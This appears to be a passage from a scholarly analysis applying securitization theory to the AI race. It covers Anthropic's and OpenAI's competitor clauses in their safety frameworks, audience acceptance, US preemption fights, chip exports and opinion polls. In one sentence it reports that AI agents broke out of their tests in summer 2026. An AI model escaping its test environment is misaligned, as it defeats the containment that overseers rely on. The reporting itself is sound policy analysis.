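### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In 2023 Anthropic made a stronger promise, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original version as a commitment to pause if the safeguards for the next level of danger were not ready. The 2023 text did allow Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

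Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do "regardless of what any other company does" from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most dangerous systems, for example, it recommends that every developer be able to resist attackers backed by the strongest states, but its own promise is to carry out ambitious research projects on security.

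Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

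Anthropic's policy still contains some commitments to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines, for now, as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches them. The policy contains no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation race rhetoric describes.

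| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What loosens the rule | A confirmed release by a less careful rival | A close race in which some rivals are careless |
| Main limit | No meaningful rise in overall risk | Own plans continue whatever rivals do |
| Who decides | Company leadership, whom the board can overrule | Chief executive and a responsible officer, plus the board and a trust if rivals' risks play a major role |
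| What the public learns | That OpenAI has adjusted its safeguards | How rivals' models and safeguards affected the decision |

The changes at Anthropic also require it to publish risk reports every three to six months, admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If a report on highly capable models omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Unlike most users of race rhetoric, Anthropic cites careless competitors as a reason for more law as well as for a weaker promise of its own. It thinks third parties should eventually govern all relevant developers, perhaps through national regulation.

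### Emergency measure or normal rule

A company that writes an exception into its rules in advance can reasonably argue that using it is not extraordinary. Everyone could read the conditions beforehand, and the company drafted them when no particular rival was pressing it. Many constitutions similarly limit what a government can do in an emergency. If OpenAI confirmed a rival's release, met its three conditions and lowered a safeguard, it would be following its published rule.

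The question is then what happens when a company adopts the exception. Anthropic's case is the clearer one, because it had a fairly firm promise before February 2026 and not afterwards. The competitor argument, which resembles a securitizing claim, seems to have mattered a good deal, since Anthropic and its executive both gave it as a reason. Anthropic had also come to find fixed lists of controls too rigid. It gave up the promise through an ordinary procedure. Under the new policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members, and earlier versions had also changed several times.

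Supporters of the change dispute the baseline. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that such policies were meant to spread good practices and prepare the ground for regulation, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. A commenter on the essay objected that the old policy was presented as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. This is slightly overstated, given the 2023 exception for extreme emergencies. But the text is the better guide to the baseline, because employees, customers and legislators could rely only on what Anthropic had published.

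The exception Anthropic wrote in 2023 was close to a textbook emergency, with a rogue state, an imminent catastrophe and a temporary loosening of its commitments. The 2026 rule is a standing arrangement for ordinary competition, and the appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4, of July 2026. Anyone who applies the baseline test from now on will find no firm promise to pause, so a decision to continue in a close race will look routine.

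Both companies also have procedures for emergencies in the everyday sense, and these add caution. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the older policy, under which the company would respond to a "safety emergency" in a released model by quickly adding safeguards. OpenAI has a fast track for its advisory group to review sudden dangers. In these procedures the danger is the model, so urgency is a reason to check it sooner, but when the danger is a rival, urgency becomes a reason to check less.

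### Safety language and lower thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their provisions on competitors in the language of risk, using terms such as thresholds, safeguards and overall levels of harm, without naming an enemy. This language usually supports precaution, but it can support less precaution when a company considers total risk worldwide and assumes that its rivals will add to that risk anyway.

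Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, go further and argue that developers use the language of safety itself to lower safety standards. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He distinguished the risk a society will accept from the measured threshold at which someone must act, and he thought engineers should supply the numbers while democratic institutions decided what was acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He proposed it during a real arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West reject the claim that competition with China excuses lower standards now.

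They argue that AI developers have taken over both jobs. Governments have not settled how much risk from AI is tolerable, so companies choose their own thresholds and justify them by pointing to the race. Developers also borrow established terms and change their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. AI companies apply the term to general-purpose models with no specific use. A military buyer who sees the familiar words may believe that a system has met a standard it was never tested against.

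The company frameworks support part of this. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers of deaths and dollars but gives no probability at which the risk becomes too high, so the phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets the company decide what level is acceptable. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and it admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

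The argument is weaker on cause and effect. Khlaaf and Myers West quote US Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, and they describe a Pentagon task force on AI models that ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. These examples show that officials favoured speed, but not that a claim about China caused any particular threshold to be lowered. AI also never had a limit like Starr's, so "lowered" means lower than the standards for reactors and weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West have a fair case for that comparison in military uses, where safety standards already existed. They are less convincing when they dismiss developers' worries about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That judgement was easier to defend in 2025, before OpenAI reported that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems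 without a person guiding each step.

### Routine and exception

Some scholars think it is a mistake to define securitization by exceptions. *‘Securitization’ revisited* groups several of them around the "Paris School", which studies what security officials do more than what leaders say. Didier Bigo argues that police, border guards and intelligence officers produce security through daily work, and that their routines join migration, asylum, terrorism and drugs into one problem. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones that states create inside airports and found that places that seem exceptional often rest on ordinary laws. Thierry Balzacq made a similar point about the European Union's linked databases, which turned some of the officials who used them into security professionals. If they are right, an analyst who looks only for suspended constitutions will miss most securitization.

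Several examples from AI support this objection. The China Initiative, which frightened Chinese-American scientists, worked through ordinary prosecutions. Anthropic's policy makes a comparison with competitors a standard part of a risk report whenever the company relies on that comparison to justify going ahead. OpenAI's reported shortening of its reviews would be a change of habit, which requires no speech or written rule.

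The baseline test answers part of the objection, because the measure need not be dramatic. If travellers in an airport waiting zone lose protections they would have a few metres further on, a rule has been set aside, even if the statute is routine. The test would also count a minor procurement rule that drops a safety requirement because of China. But when practice changes gradually through many small decisions over years, there may be no single claim that a researcher can imagine removing. In that case the test cannot be applied, and the researcher has to study budgets, forms and working habits instead of speeches. A study of race rhetoric alone would therefore understate how much the race has changed the handling of AI.

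### Whose politics is normal

In *Is securitization theory racist?*, Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019) make a more severe criticism of the theory's idea of normal politics. They argue that the Copenhagen School imagines normal politics as "reasoned, civilized dialogue" and securitization as a fall back into a racially coded state of nature. In their account, the theory treats Europe as the model of civilized politics and Africa as its disorderly opposite, and overlooks colonial violence and the racial violence of ordinary liberal government. They conclude that racist thought is part of the theory's foundations and ask whether even the concept of securitization can be saved.

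According to CRIC's *Racism and Security Studies*, the article appeared in the journal *Security Dialogue* in August 2019, and the reply came in two versions, a short one in the same journal and a much longer one online. In the long version, *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, Wæver and Buzan answer that normal politics has no particular content in their theory. It is whatever passed as normal "until an exception was installed through securitization". They cite a passage in the 1998 book explaining that undemocratic societies have rules too, and that breaking those rules under a claim of threat also counts as securitization. They leave the content of normal politics open on purpose, because the theory is about the difference securitization makes. On Europe, they answer that their case study shows Europeans treating their own violent past as the threat.

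They also accuse their critics of serious quotation errors. One long passage that Howell and Richter-Montpetit attributed to Wæver was by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, and two others came from a position that the 1998 book described only to reject. The journal issued a correction about the Sbisà passage, which Wæver and Buzan considered incomplete. Such mistakes badly weaken a case that rests on close reading. Wæver and Buzan concede that the phrase "normal politics" invites the misunderstanding, and that their early work too simply equated leaving the security mode with a return to political debate.

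The baseline test needs their definition because that definition applies to a Chinese ministry or an American company as easily as to a parliament. But as the critics' broader complaint shows, a relative baseline does not guarantee that what came before was fair. Calling a measure extraordinary identifies a change and the reason for it, and someone still has to ask who the normal arrangement was already harming.

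## The audience, and how its acceptance shows

A speaker who wants a rule set aside usually needs someone else to agree. Securitization theory is weakest at explaining who that is and how an observer can tell that they have agreed. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote in 1998 that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Léonard and Kaunert (2011), in *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*, point out that the three gave examples of securitizing actors, such as political leaders and pressure groups, but none of audiences. Wæver later conceded that the concept needed a better definition. Without one, a researcher cannot tell whether a claim about the AI race remained a securitizing move or became a securitization.

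### Utterance or persuasion

The difficulty comes from the speech act model in Wæver's early essays, which treat security as an illocutionary act, complete once a minister has spoken. But a minister who needs legislators to suspend a testing law achieves nothing until enough of them agree, so an account of that case has to be perlocutionary, based on the speech's effect on its listeners.

The Copenhagen School tried to hold both accounts at once. Léonard and Kaunert compare two statements from the 1998 book, one that the audience decides whether a securitization succeeds and another, three pages later, that the actor decides whether "something is to be handled as an existential threat". A sympathetic reader can reconcile them by supposing that the speaker chooses what to present as a threat and the audience chooses whether to accept it. But then the utterance is only a proposal and no longer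 changes anything by itself.

Stritzel calls the utterance and the social process "two rather autonomous centres of gravity", and McDonald thinks the Copenhagen School will almost certainly have to play down one of them. The choice affects what a researcher finds. Suppose a president declares on television that a rival's progress leaves no time for safety review. On the illocutionary account, the declaration itself securitizes AI, while on the persuasive account the researcher has to see what Congress does before concluding that AI has been securitized.

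Balzacq, in a 2005 article, treated securitization as persuasion, a sustained effort to convince a target audience, "based on what it knows about the world", that a development needs an immediate response. Success then depends on the circumstances, what listeners already feel, and how much power each side has. Balzacq (2011), in *A theory of securitization*, illustrates this with Demosthenes, who asked the Athenians for fifty warships to use against Philip of Macedon. Demosthenes fitted his claim to his listeners' memories and mood by admitting that Philip was a hard enemy to face, blaming "our" neglect for the city's losses, and reminding them that they had once beaten Sparta.

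Words can also change the circumstances in which people hear them. In 1678 Titus Oates invented a Catholic conspiracy to murder King Charles II, and much of Protestant England came to believe it faced a grave crisis. Balzacq uses the story to show how strong the illocutionary side can look, but the same tale would hardly have worked in a Catholic country.

Balzacq acknowledges that the persuasive account has its own problem. Researchers who insist on visible agreement miss threats that become part of a society's common sense without anyone asking for consent, but dropping the requirement means losing the idea that people establish security problems jointly. Balzacq keeps the audience but treats it as one of several elements, alongside context and official practice.

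### Whose agreement counts

A speaker rarely has only one audience. Mark Salter, borrowing from the sociologist Erving Goffman, sorts audiences into four settings: popular, elite, technocratic and scientific. Each setting has its own standards for a convincing performance. A comparison with the space race might move voters, for example, while engineers would want to know how many chips the rival has.

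Salter applied the scheme to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search large stores of personal data for signs of terrorism. Wertman and Kaunert summarize his analysis in *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022). In 2003 the plan had the support of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld (elite), the Pentagon's research agency (technocratic) and a review committee (scientific). The Senate, which Salter counts as the popular setting, rejected it, and the move failed. Putting senators in the popular setting is debatable, since they are also an elite. The case also suggests that support from three audiences is not enough if the fourth can stop the programme. Wertman and Kaunert object that the list of settings could grow without limit and gives no way to tell whose support is essential.

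The concept of the enabling audience answers part of this objection. Balzacq calls it the "empowering audience" and defines it as one that has a direct causal connection with the issue and can enable the actor to adopt the measures. It need not be a legislature. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia, for example, obtained a ruling from the religious establishment before he admitted American troops in 1990.

Balzacq also separates moral support, which is approval in opinion, from formal support, which is an authorizing decision such as a vote. *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe, 2008) uses the distinction to study Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair argued that the threat from Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction justified war. He did not get the public's moral support, but Parliament gave its formal support and British troops went to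 war.

Roe concludes that securitization has two stages. In the identification stage, people come to see an issue as a matter of security, and the public's moral support can help. In the mobilization stage, Parliament's decision on whether to permit extraordinary means counts for more. Someone can therefore accept that a threat exists but reject the measures proposed against it. A British voter could believe that Saddam had dangerous weapons and still oppose the invasion. In 1967 Israel's ministers agreed with their army that Egyptian forces threatened the country's existence, but they would not authorize a pre-emptive attack without American support.

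Wertman and Kaunert use the 1967 case to argue that the law alone does not determine who the audience is. They distinguish a legal audience, whose consent the state's rules require, from a political audience, whose consent the speaker or the legal audience only believes to be necessary. This distinction complicates Roe's case, because British ministers could lawfully have sent troops to Iraq without a vote. By this test, Parliament was as much a political audience as a legal one. Its vote mattered because Blair's government had asked for it and could hardly ignore the result.

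McDonald asks when the securitization of Iraq took place. Under the theory, it could have been when Blair described the threat, when the Commons voted, or when the troops crossed the border. If acceptance by the enabling audience is the test, the vote is the best answer, because by then Blair had permission and could still have held back. The American claim that Iraq was a threat did not succeed everywhere. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper, attributes the split between Britain and Germany to their leaders, since Blair took up the claim and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder did not.

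### Functional actors

Some people and organizations affect the outcome although they neither make the claim nor need saving. The Copenhagen School called them functional actors, a term Buzan later said he and his co-authors had "pulled out of the air". Rita Floyd tried to define it clearly in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*. The 1998 book's examples include armies, arms makers and polluting firms, but Floyd found that each already had another role in the theory. An army carries out the measures, a polluter is the source of the danger, and an arms maker that presses a government to declare a threat is requesting a securitization.

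In her view, the remaining role of functional actors is to endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of others once it is under way. Newspapers do this by choosing which claims to report and how, scientists and other experts by testing the evidence, and foreign leaders by lending or withholding legitimacy. In an argument about an AI race, functional actors would include a journalist who doubts the claim about the rival and an independent safety researcher who explains what the developer would lose by skipping a test.

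Floyd also wants to redefine the audience in the ordinary English sense, as whoever a speaker addresses. A securitizing speech promises protection to some people and warns others to stop, so she counts only these two groups as audiences. Their objections do not decide whether securitization takes place. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, many people in the affected parts of West Africa opposed the emergency measures meant to protect them, and some attacked workers who were burying the dead safely, but the measures continued. In other work, Floyd rejects the idea of a sanctioning audience, one whose approval securitization requires. Wertman and Kaunert quote her complaint that the concept reflects Wæver's view of how politics ought to work.

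Her definition is a useful reminder that the rival is also listening. It also exposes a hope, common among scholars who dislike securitization, that more democratic debate will mean less of it. But the definition classes a parliament that can block a measure as a functional actor, alongside a newspaper. The difference between the two matters more than their similarities when identifying who can suspend safety review, so the enabling audience remains the better concept for that purpose.

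### What counts as a sign

An observer who knows whose agreement counts still has to recognize it. Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia, proposed policy change as the sign of a successful securitization. *‘Securitization’ revisited* objects that policies change by degrees, so the researcher must decide how much change is enough. Governments also change policies for reasons unrelated to any threat. A good sign would have to show both that someone with the necessary power gave permission and that they gave it because of the claimed threat. Most signs are better evidence for one than the other.

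| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Who authorized the measure, when and on what terms | Whether members believed the claim or voted out of loyalty, or for something else in the same bill |
| Budget | That the body will give up other things to pay | Whether it wanted jobs or new industry anyway; spending more need not break a rule |
| Waiver | That a particular rule gave way in a particular case | Whether the official feared the threat or thought the rule pointless |
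| Silence | That nobody with the power to stop the measure did so | Whether the cause was agreement, fear or ignorance |
| Opinion poll | What people say they believe or support at one time | Whether anyone has authorized anything, and how far the answers depend on the wording |

Of the signs discussed here, only polls record people's stated opinions directly, but a poll about the threat doesn't show whether people support the measure. Someone who tells a pollster that China's progress in AI is dangerous has not agreed to cancel a safety test. A legislative vote settles what the government may do but leaves the legislators' beliefs uncertain.

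Silence is the hardest sign of acceptance to interpret. Wertman and Kaunert count an audience as supporting a move if it does not oppose it. Their example is Israel's destruction of a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert cared about Washington's view, and the absence of an American objection seems to have influenced his decision. But when Menachem Begin ordered an attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, he did not tell the Reagan administration beforehand, so its silence before the attack was not evidence of support. Silence is evidence of acceptance only when the silent party knew of the plan, could object safely, and had reason to think an objection would make a difference. This evidence is weakest where people cannot vote their rulers out or criticize them in public.

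### Three governments and a veto

Suppose three governments, A, B and C, run a joint project to build AGI. Their agreement calls for a three-month safety review before each larger training run. A member may propose skipping the review, but either of the others can veto that run within ten days. A's president announces that a rival outside the project is two months from a breakthrough, that whoever gets there first will keep the lead permanently, and that all three countries will lose their independence unless the next run starts now.

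The president is the securitizing actor, the independence of the three countries is the referent object, and the review is the rule that must be set aside. It makes sense to speak of all three countries. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, cites Sperling and Webber's argument about NATO that governments are more likely to securitize together when the threat affects the system they share.

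The announcement reaches several audiences. The project's scientists will ask how A knows what the rival is doing and whether two months is plausible. Voters in each country may rely more on how they already feel about the rival. Neither group can start or stop the run, and even wholly convincing A's voters would make no difference to the ten-day deadline. The enabling audience is the governments of B and C together, because either can veto the run. B's government also has two roles, which Wertman and Kaunert call "positional duality". It is A's audience, and it becomes a speaker if it has to persuade its own parliament.

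B and C could let the run start in three ways. B's parliament could debate the announcement and vote for a resolution that approves the run and names the rival. Opponents would have a chance to question the two-month estimate, and voters would know who was responsible. This is the clearest acceptance of the three, although B might also have voted for the run because A had promised it a larger share of the computing power.

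Alternatively, an official in B could sign a waiver that drops the review for this run only. The waiver would prove that B made an exception to the rule, but it would be weaker evidence of why, since B may have thought the review was a formality. By the baseline test, A's announcement probably made the difference if B had refused a waiver for the previous run, when nobody mentioned a rival.

C might also say nothing during the ten days. The run would then start just as it would have after a vote, but an observer would learn almost nothing about what C believes. Its ministers may have agreed, feared offending A, or failed to settle a quarrel among themselves in time. The effect of silence also depends on the agreement the three governments drafted long before anyone mentioned a breakthrough. If it had required each member's written consent for a run without review, C's silence would have stopped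 the run.

A veto holder can also accept on conditions. C might agree to a three-week review, or let the system train but forbid its release. How much such conditions achieve depends on whether they can change the outcome. In July 1914 Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary, who had the legal power to declare war on Serbia, first wanted the support of Hungary's prime minister, István Tisza, and of Germany. Tisza insisted on an ultimatum before any attack. Vienna sent one with a 48-hour limit, and Serbia's leaders could not accept it. The ultimatum formally met Tisza's condition, and the war went ahead. A three-week review would likewise not change the outcome if the project's leaders had already decided to start the run whatever the reviewers found.

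Now suppose the public in C refuses. Polls show a large majority against skipping the review, and crowds protest outside parliament. C's voters cannot veto the run, so their refusal does not stop it directly, but their government has to work out why they refuse. Better evidence about the rival might persuade them if they doubt that it is two months away, but will not help if they believe this and are more afraid of an untested system.

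C's government could let the run proceed anyway, as Blair went ahead with the invasion of Iraq. The claim would then have formal support from all three members without moral support in C. It would count as a securitization, but a fragile one. Blair needed Parliament's permission once, and a later vote could not undo the invasion. A needs C's cooperation before every training run, so an election in C could end the arrangement.

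If C vetoes the run instead, the securitizing move fails within the project, even if everyone in A and B believes the claim. Schröder's refusal in 2003 had no such effect, because Germany had no veto over American and British forces. A could still leave the project and train a system alone. B and C would then no longer be part of the enabling audience, and A's president would have to persuade whoever controls A's money and computers.

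## Which American audiences have accepted the race claim

No single body can set aside AI rules for the whole United States. Congress can override state laws, and the president can instruct federal agencies and take states to court. State legislatures and governors can write their own rules, and where no law applies, AI companies decide how to test their models. Voters elect most of the people who make these decisions but don't authorize any of them directly. All of these audiences have heard the claim that America will lose to China if it slows down.

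As with Britain and Iraq, an audience can accept that a threat exists without accepting the measure proposed to meet it. Most Americans, including those in office, agree that Chinese progress in AI matters, but far fewer see it as a reason to drop safety rules. Some of the rules that were dropped would probably have been dropped even without the race claim.

### Congress and the ban on state laws

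Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states write most of the binding rules. Opponents of those rules can ask Congress to preempt them, meaning to override them with a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill, which contained no federal safety rules to replace those laws.

Supporters of the moratorium based part of their case on competition with China. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, all claimed that regulation could make the country lose its technological lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer. The speakers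 named a rival and a rule that should give way, but these are weak securitizing moves by the three-part test because a country that has fallen behind can usually catch up.

The House vote is poor evidence that members accepted even this much. The bill ran to hundreds of pages on taxes and spending, and it passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the bill contained the moratorium.

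On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted separately on the moratorium and removed it from the budget bill, 99 to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the vote among a run of setbacks for the technology industry. It is the clearest refusal by any American enabling audience, because senators had heard the argument about China and rejected the request in a recorded vote.

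The margin exaggerates how many senators rejected the argument, though. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it once it had plainly lost. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, wanted states to stay free to protect children and musicians from AI. Senators like her could believe that China was a threat and still think that the threat did not outweigh what their states would lose.

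Since then, supporters of preemption have asked for less each time. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve any state law stronger than the federal one.

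Obernolte had not signed on to those changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Its members accept that the race matters but don't see it as a reason to give up safety rules.

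### The president and the White House Accord

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump was a receptive audience and soon became the message's most powerful speaker.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Transformer, officials wanted to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state rules, and speed up government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. But they also wanted one kind of safety review, in which federal experts would evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks.

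Five months after the Senate vote, Trump tried to achieve by executive order part of what senators had refused. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, refers to a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Its two main provisions, described in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), require the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.

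Of everything Trump has done on AI, this order comes closest to an extraordinary measure. Overriding state law is normally a matter for Congress, which had just declined to do so. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". But the order does not itself void any state law. Federal lawyers have to persuade judges to strike the laws down, so the courts are the enabling audience for this part of the race claim. In late November 2026 it was still uncertain whether a ruling would come before Congress wrote a statute.

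Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before the courts ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". However, Polis had asked legislators to revise the original law on the day he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

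In September 2026 the argument moved from state laws to the pace of AI development. AI agents had broken out of their tests that summer, and even the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

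On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies for a lunch of about two hours and announced an accord on self-regulation, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reports in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* that under the accord the companies will let independent bodies evaluate their models and will meet regularly to agree on best practices, but the government will not issue new binding rules.

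The accord does not fit the usual picture of securitization. Trump suspended no federal safety rules that day, because almost none existed. He endorsed outside evaluation in principle but refused to make it compulsory or to slow development. The race claim served to keep AI largely free of rules, which takes far less political effort than adopting an emergency measure.

### The China threat as an argument against chip sales

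Trump's government has been much less strict about selling chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About 150,000 of these were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the model concerned.

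An official who believed that a Chinese lead would end American independence would be unlikely to approve such sales. Sacks, however, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, and he defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That goal is coherent for a contest over markets but hard to reconcile with a race for survival.

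Members of Congress from both parties have used the China threat to argue against the administration. In November, a scandal broke over Nvidia and one of its customers, a Singapore company accused of helping to send restricted chips to China. Lawmakers then revived several export bills, including one that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, but its final text was not settled at the start of December.

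A president who tells the country that it is in a race with China gives his opponents a standard to hold him to, as Harry Truman did with his warnings about communism. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) recounts that in 1947 Truman wanted money to keep communists out of power in Greece and Turkey, and a Republican senator reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman got the money, but Republicans then used his warnings to attack him for doing too little against the communists in China. In 1948 he felt obliged to fund the Chinese Nationalists, although he had compared this to pouring money down a rat hole.

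### The states

In California, the race claim may have helped to defeat an AI safety bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies to test their powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged residents to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. A year later he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

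Opponents of state laws in 2026 have often argued instead that the laws are costly and confusing. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA also estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, stressed the need for "a harmonized national approach". In Keith's (2026) account of the debate, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers talks about compliance and small businesses and does not mention China.

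Utah is a better test of party loyalty. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, wrote a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill", and the bill died there.

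Utah's senators were the enabling audience for that bill, and they gave the White House what it wanted. The quoted parts of the letter contain no argument about a rival, so the senators may only have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a president of their own party. Republican voters did not punish the bill's author, Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

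### What the public chooses

Since 2025 pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans to choose between speed and safety rules, and respondents have favoured the rules each time. The questions differ in which drawback of the rules they mention. Gallup mentioned slower development in a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group associated with Eric Schmidt that promotes American technological leadership. Fox News mentioned China in December 2025, as did Change Research in April 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, but each of its questions included the counterargument. The newest of these polls, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions only slower development, like Gallup's.

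| Pollster and date | Sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | U.S. adults | Keep safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast, 11% unsure |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Voters | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
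| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or lighter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Support or oppose required independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |

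Naming China does not reverse the answer. It may shrink the majority, since Swartz gives no percentage for the trade-off and reports that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. Even so, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned that the lead might be lost. Some of the wording favours caution, because few people will tell an interviewer that they prefer careless development. Quinnipiac's respondents also only had to agree with a proposal, not choose between two. But Gallup's sponsor would presumably have welcomed more enthusiasm for speed, and the result was still lopsided.

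None of these questions contains a full securitizing claim. Pollsters asked respondents to weigh safety against a slower pace or a lost lead, but never to imagine that the country's survival depended on skipping a test. A believer in the race could fairly say that the public has rejected only a weaker version of the argument. The answers would be more informative if a pollster described a permanent Chinese advantage and then asked whether to skip a particular review.

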